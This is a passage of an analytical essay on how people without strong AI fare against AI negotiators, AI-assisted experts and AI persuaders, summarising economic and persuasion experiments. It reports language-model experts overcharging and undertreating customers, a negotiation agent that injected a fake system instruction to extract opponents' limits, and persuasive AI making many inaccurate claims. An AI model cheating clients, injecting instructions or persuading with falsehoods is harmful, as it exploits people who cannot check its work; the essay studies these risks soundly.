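| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

(A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the choice of model made no difference.)

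The price estimates compare the same item across markets. The mean price was $20.05, so a person with Haiku received about 13% less as a seller and paid about 12% more as a buyer. The average person in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so having Haiku would have cost them about $14 in total. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

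Some of this gap may come from finding better trading partners rather than haggling, though the bike's owner is $27 worse off either way. The estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have spotted better opportunities.

The volunteers also had little reason to bargain hard. They were Anthropic employees trading with colleagues, typically over something worth $12. One of them asked his agent not to be "a haggler" because he wanted his coworkers to think well of him. A strong agent that represents a business might bargain much harder.

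### A loss that people did not notice

After the trading, participants rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result.

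A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance (p = 0.345). But the test would also have missed a moderate preference, because a significant result required at least 20 of the 28 people to agree. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone may prefer the bundle with the snowboard even if her agent overpaid for it. So the ranking doesn't prove that people failed to notice the difference. The fairness ratings are better evidence because they concern individual deals.

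The participants had more information than a customer normally would, because they saw the results of all four markets side by side. Someone whose agent sells her bike for $38 usually wouldn't find out that a stronger agent could have sold it for $65.

A person who can't see a gap has no reason to copy the other side's methods, switch to a better agent or complain to a regulator. The imitator in the games of Duersch and colleagues, for example, changes what he does only after seeing that his opponent earned more. Competition between the companies that sell agents won't help her much either if customers can't tell which agent gets better prices, a problem common to services whose quality buyers can't judge. Professional Go players could measure their own mistakes because Leela Zero scored every move. But to measure a negotiator's mistakes, somebody has to run the same deals twice, as Anthropic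 did, or collect prices from many customers and publish them.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively. One wrote, "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude identify these participants from their interviews. Their items sold for about $6 more than other people's, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was $0.95 (p = 0.275). As buyers, they paid $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778).

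The results suggest, but do not establish, that a tactic passed on in words does not replace ability. An agent told to "lowball at first" still has to judge how low to go and when to stop. But Anthropic did not design the experiment to test this. It assigned models at random but let people choose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise. A p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction, so aggressive buyers might really have saved $3 an item, more than Opus saved.

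Other experiments found that instructions affect an agent's results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained over cars. The paper reports large differences in "machine fluency", the ability to make an agent pursue one's own goals. These differences depended partly on who had written the instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an MIT competition in which participants wrote prompts for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, many entrants expected a ruthless agent to win, but cold and ruthless agents tended to do worse.

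Acting tough can also lose the deal. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), agents told to act as angry buyers got sellers to cut their prices steeply but almost never closed a sale.

According to MIT Sloan, one of the more successful agents in the MIT competition sent its opponent a message that looked like a system instruction. In it, the agent asked for three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that it would not see the answers. Some opponents then revealed their limits. A person without AI could type the same message, but like Pelrine's trick against KataGo, it exploits a fault that developers can repair.

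*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the strongest effect of an instruction. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract and told each agent how much value a deal would lose with every round of delay. These numbers explained 90% of the variation the experiment's design produced in how the two sides split the gains. A company in a hurry could therefore tell its agent to bargain as if the company had plenty of time, without spending anything, and anyone with an agent could copy this plan. But in the experiment both sides knew each other's patience and had no reason to doubt it, whereas a real opponent may not believe the claim.

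### Does the better model win?

Anthropic's price gaps are about equal for buyers and sellers, but an earlier and larger test, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found that weaker agents lost more as sellers than as buyers. Nine models bargained over real products, including cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Compared with a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining against itself, weaker models facing DeepSeek-R1 received 7–14% less as sellers and paid 1–2% more as buyers. The average price in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so it mostly reflects house sales.

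The list price probably explains much of the difference, because it limited a weak buyer's loss. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the buyer got a discount of about 6%, so a weak buyer who got no discount would have paid only about 6.5% more, unless she paid above the list price. A weak seller had no similar limit until the price fell to the wholesale cost. The used goods in Anthropic's office had no list price, so nothing similar limited a buyer's loss there.

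Researchers disagree about whether better models are better bargainers. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models in one family got better deals in both roles. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between size and results across the models tested. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared people with four language models, concludes that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but several of the four were small and are now old.

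Liang and Xu's results can reconcile some of this. The stronger models created more value from a deal, but the company that made a model predicted who got that value better than the model's strength did. When two agents from the same company negotiated, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Replacing the buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2% when the seller also used an OpenAI model. But Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models.

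Liang and Xu present this as a qualification of *Project Deal*, which compared two models from one company. If they are right, a small firm can't choose a negotiating agent by its score on general tests, since a very capable model may concede too much when selling. The firm would need results from actual bargaining, so someone would again have to measure the gap.

The weakest models also made the cruder mistake of accepting contracts that lost money for one side. They did this in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend checking the profit automatically before signing. In a simple case, a person who knows her own costs can do the same check on paper.

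### People who bargain for themselves

Everyone in Anthropic's market bargained through an agent, so its results compare weak AI with strong AI. In laboratory experiments, unassisted people have bargained directly against an AI and done surprisingly well.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, recruited 78 people in Osaka to divide 100 points with a partner. Player 1 makes an offer. If Player 2 rejects it, she makes a counteroffer, and if that fails too, Player 1 makes a final offer. Each delay cuts a deal's value to 60% of what it was for Player 1 and to 40% for Player 2. A third of the participants played one another, and the rest played OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

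| Average points earned by people | Against people | Against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| As Player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 |
| As Player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 |

Both differences are statistically significant. Someone who played each role equally often would average 46.5 points against the AI and 44.7 against people.

GPT-5.4 did little to exploit its position as Player 1. In the group where its earnings went to nobody, it offered 40 of the 100 points to Player 2 in 128 of its 130 opening moves. If both players were purely selfish, Player 1 could open by offering only 16. He could demand all 100 points in the last stage, and those points would be worth 60 to him one stage earlier. Player 2 would therefore have to offer him 60 in the second stage and keep 40, which would be worth only 16 to her in the first stage because of the delay.

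An offer of 16 might have failed, because people often reject deals they consider unfair. But the researchers gave the AI little more than the rules and the history of the current round, and it remembered nothing from earlier rounds. A company could tell its agent to find the lowest offer people accept and let it learn from thousands of customers. The game also has no hidden information and requires little calculation. In a study by Chen and Huang, cited by Fu and colleagues, human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. Most outcomes resembled those between people, but the AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

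Unassisted people may even gain from other people's agents. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one version of the game, anyone could hand a turn to an AI agent. Players in that version who made all their own proposals earned 21.6% more than people in earlier groups without AI, and slightly more than the players who used the agent. A trade can make both sides better off, and the agents tended to propose trades with larger joint gains than people did.

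The 21.6% is weak evidence, however. It is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.16), and players chose whether to use the agent, so the better bargainers may have chosen to play alone. Some of them may also have used it to answer other players' proposals. In another version, where the same AI only gave advice, about as many AI-assisted offers were accepted, with similar joint gains, but the players who made their own proposals gained nothing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that self-selection probably explains part of the result.

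People also treat AI opponents less generously, so using an agent can leave its owner with less. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which any two of three players could agree on how to split 12 points. The screen labelled some players as AI, but people made every decision. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Likewise, human proposers in Osaka offered an average of 41.7 points to people and 38.2 to the AI.

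Two experiments gave different results on whether it helps an agent if people know that it acts for a person. Godazgar and colleagues found almost the same penalty when they described the AI as someone's delegate. In Osaka, people accepted 98% of the AI's unequal opening offers when its earnings might go to another participant, and 86% when they went to nobody. The two games differ in many ways. For example, participants in Osaka knew that their own pay might depend on what an AI earned.

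The 18% penalty protects unassisted people only if others know who is using AI. In Zhu and Thain's experiment the other players didn't know, and a real negotiator can often hide it too. Requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore give people without agents a small advantage. That advantage might not be enough, because the label experiment held skill constant and a good agent could be worth more than 18% to its owner.

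### When a fixed price protects the weaker side

A buyer who fears losing a negotiation may prefer a shop with fixed prices, but she benefits only if the fixed price is lower than the one she would have negotiated. In Zhu and Sun's experiment, a strong buyer got about 6% off the retail price and the weakest buyers about 3%. On a $1,000 product, they would pay about $940 and $970. If half the customers were of each kind, a seller who had to charge everyone the same price could keep the same revenue by charging $955, which would save the weak buyer $15. If the seller stopped giving discounts instead, both buyers would pay $1,000, and the weak buyer would pay $30 more than she did by negotiating.

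A posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which puts the seller in a strong bargaining position. In the Osaka game, a selfish Player 1 could demand nearly everything if Player 2 had no chance to make a counteroffer. Shops are restrained because their customers can go elsewhere. Buyers with AI can compare hundreds of sellers and push prices down for everyone, much as active investors keep prices accurate for index holders. This helps an unassisted buyer only if the seller has competitors and can't charge her more than it charges buyers with AI. If an AI sets a separate "fixed" price for each customer, the seller is still bargaining, but the customer can't make a counteroffer.

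A weaker form of the rule would ban charging more than the list price but still allow discounts. Some buyer agents in Zhu and Sun's experiment paid more than the list price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. This ban would have prevented that without taking anything from buyers who bargain well.

Holding firm on price solves only part of the problem for a seller without AI. In Anthropic's market, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the same stone, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A firm price of $40 would have recovered at most $5 of the $30 difference. Most of the loss came from not knowing what the ruby could sell for. An auction would have served this seller better, because bidding reveals what buyers will pay.

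Standard contracts also fix the other terms, such as delivery, cancellation and who pays if something goes wrong. Few customers read them, but when thousands of people sign the same text, one consumer group or court can examine it for all. That protection disappears if a company's AI writes a different contract for each customer. It is also weak if the company writes the standard text and nobody checks it.

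AI may make fixed terms rarer. Large companies have often given small suppliers standard terms because a human negotiator costs more than a small contract is worth. Liang and Xu report that Walmart now uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate such contracts with thousands of suppliers. Some suppliers may get better terms, but they all now have to bargain.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, published in 2026, mentions two other remedies: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The first would help people who have no agent. The second could leave people with weaker agents trading mostly with one another, which would do little for a supplier whose main customer is Walmart.

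Even small losses on prices can affect a household's share of wealth. Suppose a household earns 100, spends 90 and saves 10. If it pays 2% more for everything, as the weakest buyers did in Zhu and Sun's experiment, the same purchases cost 91.8 and it saves 8.2, which is 18% less. Today the household haggles over only a small part of what it buys, so the actual loss is much smaller, but it would grow if sellers replaced more posted prices with negotiating agents.

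## Hiring an AI-equipped expert whose work one cannot judge

A person without capable AI can hire an expert who has it, such as a lawyer for a dispute with a landlord or a financial adviser for managing savings. If the expert uses the AI in the client's interest, the client gets much of the benefit without owning any AI. But people hire experts because they lack the expert's knowledge, so they often can't tell whether the expert served them well.

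*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for services whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. One of its examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient may feel fine afterwards, but he doesn't know whether he needed the operation.

### A dispute that costs 2 or 6 to settle

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out a simple model of such services, which later experiments adopted. Suppose that settling a dispute is worth 10 to a tenant. A quick letter settles a simple dispute and costs the lawyer 2. A complicated dispute requires a full review of the records and the law, which costs her 6 and would also settle a simple dispute. The two kinds are equally common, and only the lawyer can tell which kind the tenant has.

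The expert can cheat her client in three ways. Undertreatment means sending a quick letter when the dispute needs a full review, so he pays and still has the dispute. Overtreatment means doing a full review when a letter would have been enough. Overcharging means sending a quick letter and billing him for a full review.

Suppose for now that she can bill only for work she has done. Her incentives then depend on her margins, the differences between her prices and her costs.

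| Price of letter / review | Lawyer's margin | What pays her best | Tenant's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 9 | 3 / 3 | No difference | 3 if she is honest |
| 6 / 8 | 4 / 2 | Always a letter | −1 |
| 4 / 9 | 2 / 3 | Always a review | 1 |

With prices of 5 and 9 she earns 3 whatever she recommends, so she has no reason to lie. With prices of 6 and 8 she earns more from letters. The tenant then gains 4 if his dispute is simple and loses 6 if it is complicated.

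Equal margins don't help if the tenant can't check what the lawyer did. At prices of 5 and 9, she could send a letter, bill for a review and earn 7. Verifiable work, meaning that the client can prove what he received, prevents this overcharging. Liability, a legal duty to solve the problem, prevents undertreatment. Neither rule forbids overtreatment, but a lawyer who is liable and whose work nobody can check has no reason to overtreat, because pretending to do a review costs her less than doing one. If her work is verifiable, only equal margins remove the incentive to overtreat.

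Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that either rule ensures that every client gets the right service, provided that clients are alike and stay with the expert who diagnoses them. When work is verifiable, clients infer from prices what an expert will be tempted to do, and they avoid experts who earn a higher margin on some services than on others. This requires them to know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is a very strong assumption.

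The assumption is even stronger when the expert has AI. If AI cuts the cost of a quick letter from 2 to 1, the lawyer's margins at prices of 5 and 9 become 4 and 3, so she earns more by sending letters to everyone. Her prices haven't changed, so the tenant has no warning. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that a uniform hourly rate, common in car repair, may be a sign of equal margins. But the tenant can learn little from an hourly rate if an AI does the review in minutes and the lawyer decides how many hours to bill.

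### What sellers did when they could cheat

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the model on 936 students, using the same costs and values. Groups of four sellers and four customers interacted for 16 rounds, and anyone who didn't trade in a round earned 1.6. The table shows the results when the computer paired each customer with a random seller.

| | No rule | Verifiable work | Liability | Both |
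|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | – | – |
| Overcharging | 88% | – | 75% | – |
| Possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Customer's average earnings | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but making the work verifiable had almost no effect. Without liability, customers would have earned more by never trading. The theory's prediction about verifiability failed because only about 4% of the price pairs in the verifiable market gave the seller the same margin on both treatments. Sellers most often chose prices of 6 and 8. These look fair because they split the gains evenly if the seller is honest, but they reward undertreatment. Even the few sellers with equal margins, who had no reason to lie, gave 40% of the customers with small problems the expensive treatment.

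Competition helped customers most when sellers were liable. Under a liability rule, customers' average earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56 when they could choose among four sellers. With verifiable work but no liability, average earnings rose from 1.06 to 2.18. With neither rule, competition cut the average price from 7.08 to 5.35, but sellers undertreated 73% of the customers who had a large problem. So a client who shops around for a cheap adviser may get a lower price for a service that doesn't work.

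Experts also adjust their behavior to how much a customer seems to know. For *What drives taxi drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter sent undercover passengers on taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took longer detours, a form of overtreatment, with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and were more likely to inflate the bill for passengers who seemed not to know the local fares. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of outpatient care, cites the taxi experiment and two studies of repair shops as evidence that experts behave better when customers are better informed. An unassisted client lacks that protection. A driver has to guess what a passenger knows from an accent or a question about the route, but an adviser's AI could read all of a client's messages and estimate much more precisely what he would fail to notice.

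### Language models as the expert

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran a single round of the same market with about 300 American adults as experts and about 300 as customers. He then replaced the human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, and told it to earn as much as possible for its owner.

Roughly 30% of the human experts planned to cheat at least one customer. With no rule in force, the AI cheated whenever it could, always providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. In the simplest version it charged 5, so customers got an average of 0 from a visit and 1.6 from staying away. Fewer customers went to an AI expert (44–50%, depending on the version) than to a human one (66%).

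Under liability, people trusted the AI as much as human experts, and about 78% used the expert in either case. But the AI charged everyone 8, and a group of four customers earned 3.3 less in total than with human experts. A version of the AI that had seen records of simulated markets charged 6, and its customers did better than customers of human experts. Liability therefore ensures that the client gets a working service, but not that he keeps a fair part of what it earns him. If his adviser gains much more from each job than he does, his share of their wealth can shrink even as he grows richer.

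These results do not show that AI is more dishonest than people in general. The students in the 2011 experiment cheated far more often than Erlei's human experts. His AI also had instructions to be selfish, although in simulations it often cheated without them.

Erlei next let human experts delegate their decisions to the AI, and a large majority did. In one version, the experts could also choose the AI's goal. When customers couldn't see this choice and no other rule applied, 53% of experts picked a selfish AI, which had the lowest prices. When customers could see it, only 11% did, and the share of experts who picked an AI that maximised the joint earnings of expert and customer rose from 20% to 58%. Customers' average earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9.

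Disclosing an AI's goal could therefore protect people who have no other way to judge an adviser. But the customers could rely on the disclosure because the researcher controlled the AI and guaranteed that the stated goal was the real one, while a real client would see only a claim on a website. An AI that maximises joint earnings can also still overcharge the client, because moving money from client to expert leaves the total unchanged. In Erlei's simulated markets with AI on both sides and a liability rule, an AI with this goal overcharged 92% of the time.

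A client might try to protect himself by having a basic AI agent choose the expert. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both expert and customer over 16 rounds. The customer agents mostly looked for low prices and ignored which treatment would earn the expert more. Expert agents that weren't instructed to care about customers planned to undertreat at least 87% of large problems in the markets with no rule, and the customer agents kept coming back. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the best models, but a poor client may not be able to afford one of the best.

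### A loyal adviser with a poor AI

The only danger considered so far is that the expert cheats, but a client also has to worry about whether the expert's AI is any good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave differences in ability out of their model, and the expert's diagnosis was always correct in these experiments.

Suppose the tenant's lawyer is honest and charges 5 and 9, but her AI mistakes one dispute in five for the other kind. The tenant's average gain falls from 3 to 2, while the lawyer still earns 3 from every client, even with a bad AI. Equal margins remove her reason to lie but give her no financial reason to get the diagnosis right.

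A legal duty to put the client first doesn't solve this either, because the expert may sincerely believe that her AI is good. Strict liability for the result would make her pay when the AI misses a complicated dispute, but she could avoid that risk by fully reviewing every client's case, and the clients would pay for it.

Some failures are easy to catch. In 2023 a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former attorney, filed a court document citing cases that an AI had invented. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. It is much harder to notice that an AI chose the weaker of two real arguments, or accepted a worse settlement than it could have got.

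In a dispute, the quality of the other side's AI also matters. An adviser with a competent AI may still get a tenant worse terms each year if the landlord has a better one. The tenant is unlikely to notice, since even Anthropic's volunteers, who could compare the results side by side, rated deals made by its weaker and stronger agents as equally fair.

### Remedies for a client who cannot read the evidence

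A client can ask for a second opinion without understanding either expert's reasons, because he only has to see whether they agree. If two honest lawyers are each wrong one time in five on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time and are right in 94% of those cases. If both repeat the answer of the same AI, which is also wrong one time in five, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. The client then pays for a second opinion that gives him only false confidence. When the experts disagree, he still doesn't know whom to believe. He does better to consult someone who will not get the job, since that person gains nothing by recommending more work.

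A free chatbot could provide a second opinion. *Directional AI Advice* reports that generative AI can change the relationship between doctors and patients by giving patients more information. But Erlei cites a field experiment on repairs in which customers who could diagnose the fault themselves got no better outcomes, although online ratings did improve outcomes. A person with a general chatbot may also not know enough to judge its answers.

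Ratings are a form of reputation, which works only if customers can recognise bad service. A tenant can tell that his dispute is still unsettled, but not that a cheaper letter would have settled it. When the 2011 experiment imposed no rule, letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment hardly changed, and customers still earned less than they would have by staying out of the market. These customers knew only their own experience, whereas public ratings combine the experience of thousands.

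In Erlei and Meub's simulations, reputation could harm customers. When the experts were selfish, customer agents earned 0.87 a round if they could recognise the experts and 2.50 if they could not. When the experts had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised earnings from 1.61 to 2.87. Good ratings also become outdated when an adviser switches to another AI, and clients may never hear about the switch.

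Payment by result does more than the other remedies in the tenant's example. Suppose he pays 8 if the dispute is settled and nothing otherwise. For a simple dispute, the lawyer earns 6 by sending a letter and 2 by doing a review. For a complicated one, she earns 2 by doing a review and loses 2 by sending a letter. She therefore earns the most by giving each client the service he needs. If her AI is wrong one time in five, her average profit falls from 4 to 3.2, while the tenant's average gain falls only from 2 to 1.8. She now bears most of the loss from a bad AI, so she has a reason to buy a better one.

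However, she earns three times as much from a simple dispute as from a complicated one, so she would like to turn complicated cases away. AI makes it easy to screen clients before accepting them, and the people with the hardest problems might find no lawyer at all. Payment by result also works only when both sides can see the result and it doesn't depend mainly on luck. A financial adviser who takes 20% of any gain and bears no losses can profit by taking pointless risks. If she bets 10 of a client's 100 on a fair coin toss, she earns 2 if the bet wins and nothing if it loses, so on average she gains 1 and the client loses 1.

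Certification lets somebody who can judge the work do so for people who can't. A certifier could give an AI a thousand past disputes with known answers and publish its score, which would address the worry about competence. But a certificate for a model doesn't show how an adviser uses it. In Erlei and Meub's market with no rule and no reputation, selfish experts planned to undertreat every customer with a large problem, while the same model planned to do so in only 6% of cases when instructed to maximise joint earnings. The certifier would have to check the adviser's instructions as well as the model, and check again whenever either changed. If the adviser pays for the certificate, the certifier has a reason to be lenient.

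Clients can also own the intermediary together, as members of a credit union do. No outside owners would then profit from overcharging them, but they would still need someone to judge the AI.

### Doctors and pilots

A good reply is that people already trust doctors and pilots whose work they cannot assess, and they are much better off than if they treated their own illnesses or stayed at home. Perhaps a client can likewise benefit from an AI without understanding it.

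The comparison is fair, but passengers rely on much more than the pilot's good character. The pilot is on the plane with them and has nothing to sell them. Everyone can see whether the plane arrives safely. Pilots must pass regular tests, and independent investigators study serious accidents and publish their findings so that other airlines can avoid the same mistakes.

Medicine has some of these protections. Doctors need a licence, and they risk a lawsuit if they neglect a patient. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention separating doctors from pharmacies, so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe. In Japan, where many doctors sold drugs, a study cited by Dulleck and colleagues found that the profit on each drug influenced what they prescribed. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member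 of a doctor's family. Some of that gap may have other causes, but it suggests that medicine protects patients better against neglect than against unnecessary treatment.

Overtreatment is hard to police because even specialists struggle to measure it. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) notes that medical guidelines usually lack the detail to decide whether a particular patient needed a particular treatment. Advice on a lawsuit or an investment is hard to judge for the same reason, and often no guideline covers it.

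Some of these institutions already cover AI-assisted advice. A lawyer who uses AI still needs a licence, and she remains responsible for what she files in court. Clients can sue for negligence, but they often can't prove it, and Erlei points out that real markets enforce liability imperfectly. Other protections are weak or missing. Licensing exams test the lawyer but not the AI she uses, and nobody investigates bad AI-assisted advice as routinely as plane crashes. Many companies also use conversational AI to steer their customers' purchases, so the adviser and the seller are the same firm.

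AI could make some of this supervision easier than it is for human experts. An adviser can store every instruction she gave the AI and everything it produced, and an inspector with access to these records could see whether she billed for a review that never happened. An inspector could also repeat the Athens taxi experiment on a much larger scale by sending an advisory service thousands of invented clients who have the same problem but seem to know different amounts about it. If the clients who seem ignorant get worse or more expensive advice, the service is exploiting them. The inspector would need the legal right to run such tests, and probably a capable AI to write convincing clients.

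## AI persuaders and people who face them without help

A voter who lets an AI talk her into supporting a policy keeps her savings and her vote, whereas a tenant who overpays his lawyer ends up with less money. A count of who owns what would show no change for the voter, but she may now use her savings and vote for an end that somebody else chose. In Christiano's terms, she has kept her share of influence but lost some of its flexibility.

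Both of Christiano's worries about persuasion are more serious for people without AI. A listener has no AI to answer persuaders on her behalf, and a group that wants to win over the public must rely on human speakers to compete with AI ones, however good its case is.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had leading AI models and several kinds of human persuader compete to influence 6,923 people in text chats. In three of the four experiments, each listener rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told her whether her partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows each group's effect compared with that control.

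| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. AI still did better than every group. Among listeners who had opposed the proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

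The researchers then tested whether people could copy the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

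The debaters knew the AI's strategy in detail but still couldn't carry it out. The main obstacle seems to have been speed. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

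Some of this handicap came from the experiment's design. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the debaters couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign could give its volunteers prepared paragraphs to paste in. These would help only in the situations they were written for, but the same objections probably come up repeatedly in arguments about a single policy.

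In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio of about three to one is rough, but the AI clearly had the larger effect.

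Most of the change in opinion did not last. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the listeners again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, the last too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

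A listener therefore tends to recover most of her flexibility if she doesn't act before the effect fades. But she doesn't recover a donation she has made or a vote she has cast. A campaign that contacts voters in the week before an election needs its effect to last only a few days.

### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger project, tested which features of an AI make it persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The conversations moved opinions 41–52% more than a 200-word message written by the same AI, and 36–42% of their effect remained a month later.

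Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it just to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the listener added less than 1 point. On the study's estimates, training a model with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

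A group without a leading model might therefore obtain a persuasive one. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download and had it produce at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A second model then chose the reply most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. But the second model had been trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes in opinion, which a small charity could hardly collect. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported both projects, does not allow the 2026 transcripts to be shared, partly because they could help people train persuasive models. This policy also keeps the data from grassroots groups that want to respond to manipulators.

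The methods that made AI more persuasive often made it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the AI was persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

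Listeners seem to be poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The volume of claims alone would make checking difficult. A listener who spent two minutes on each of 37 claims would need 74 minutes to check a 14-minute conversation.

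### Good reasons and manipulation

A person who changes her mind for a good reason still controls her vote, and may even use it better for her own ends. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides the speaker's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid scrutiny. Only manipulation clearly reduces her flexibility in the relevant sense.

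We can't tell from a 13-point shift on a political question which of the two occurred. The AI mostly made factual claims, which suggests that it persuaded people with reasons, but listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones can't evaluate those reasons properly. The donation experiment is similarly ambiguous. The AI had instructions to explain what a gift would achieve, but listeners also rated it higher than the canvassers for drawing them into gradually larger commitments.

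Questions with known answers allow a cleaner test. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had been assigned to argue for.

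| Correct answers | Person as persuader | Claude as persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude was more helpful than a human persuader when it argued for the truth and more harmful when it didn't. Based on these averages, Claude would need to argue for the right answer at least 55% of the time for a quiz taker to do as well as she would alone, compared with 50% for a human persuader.

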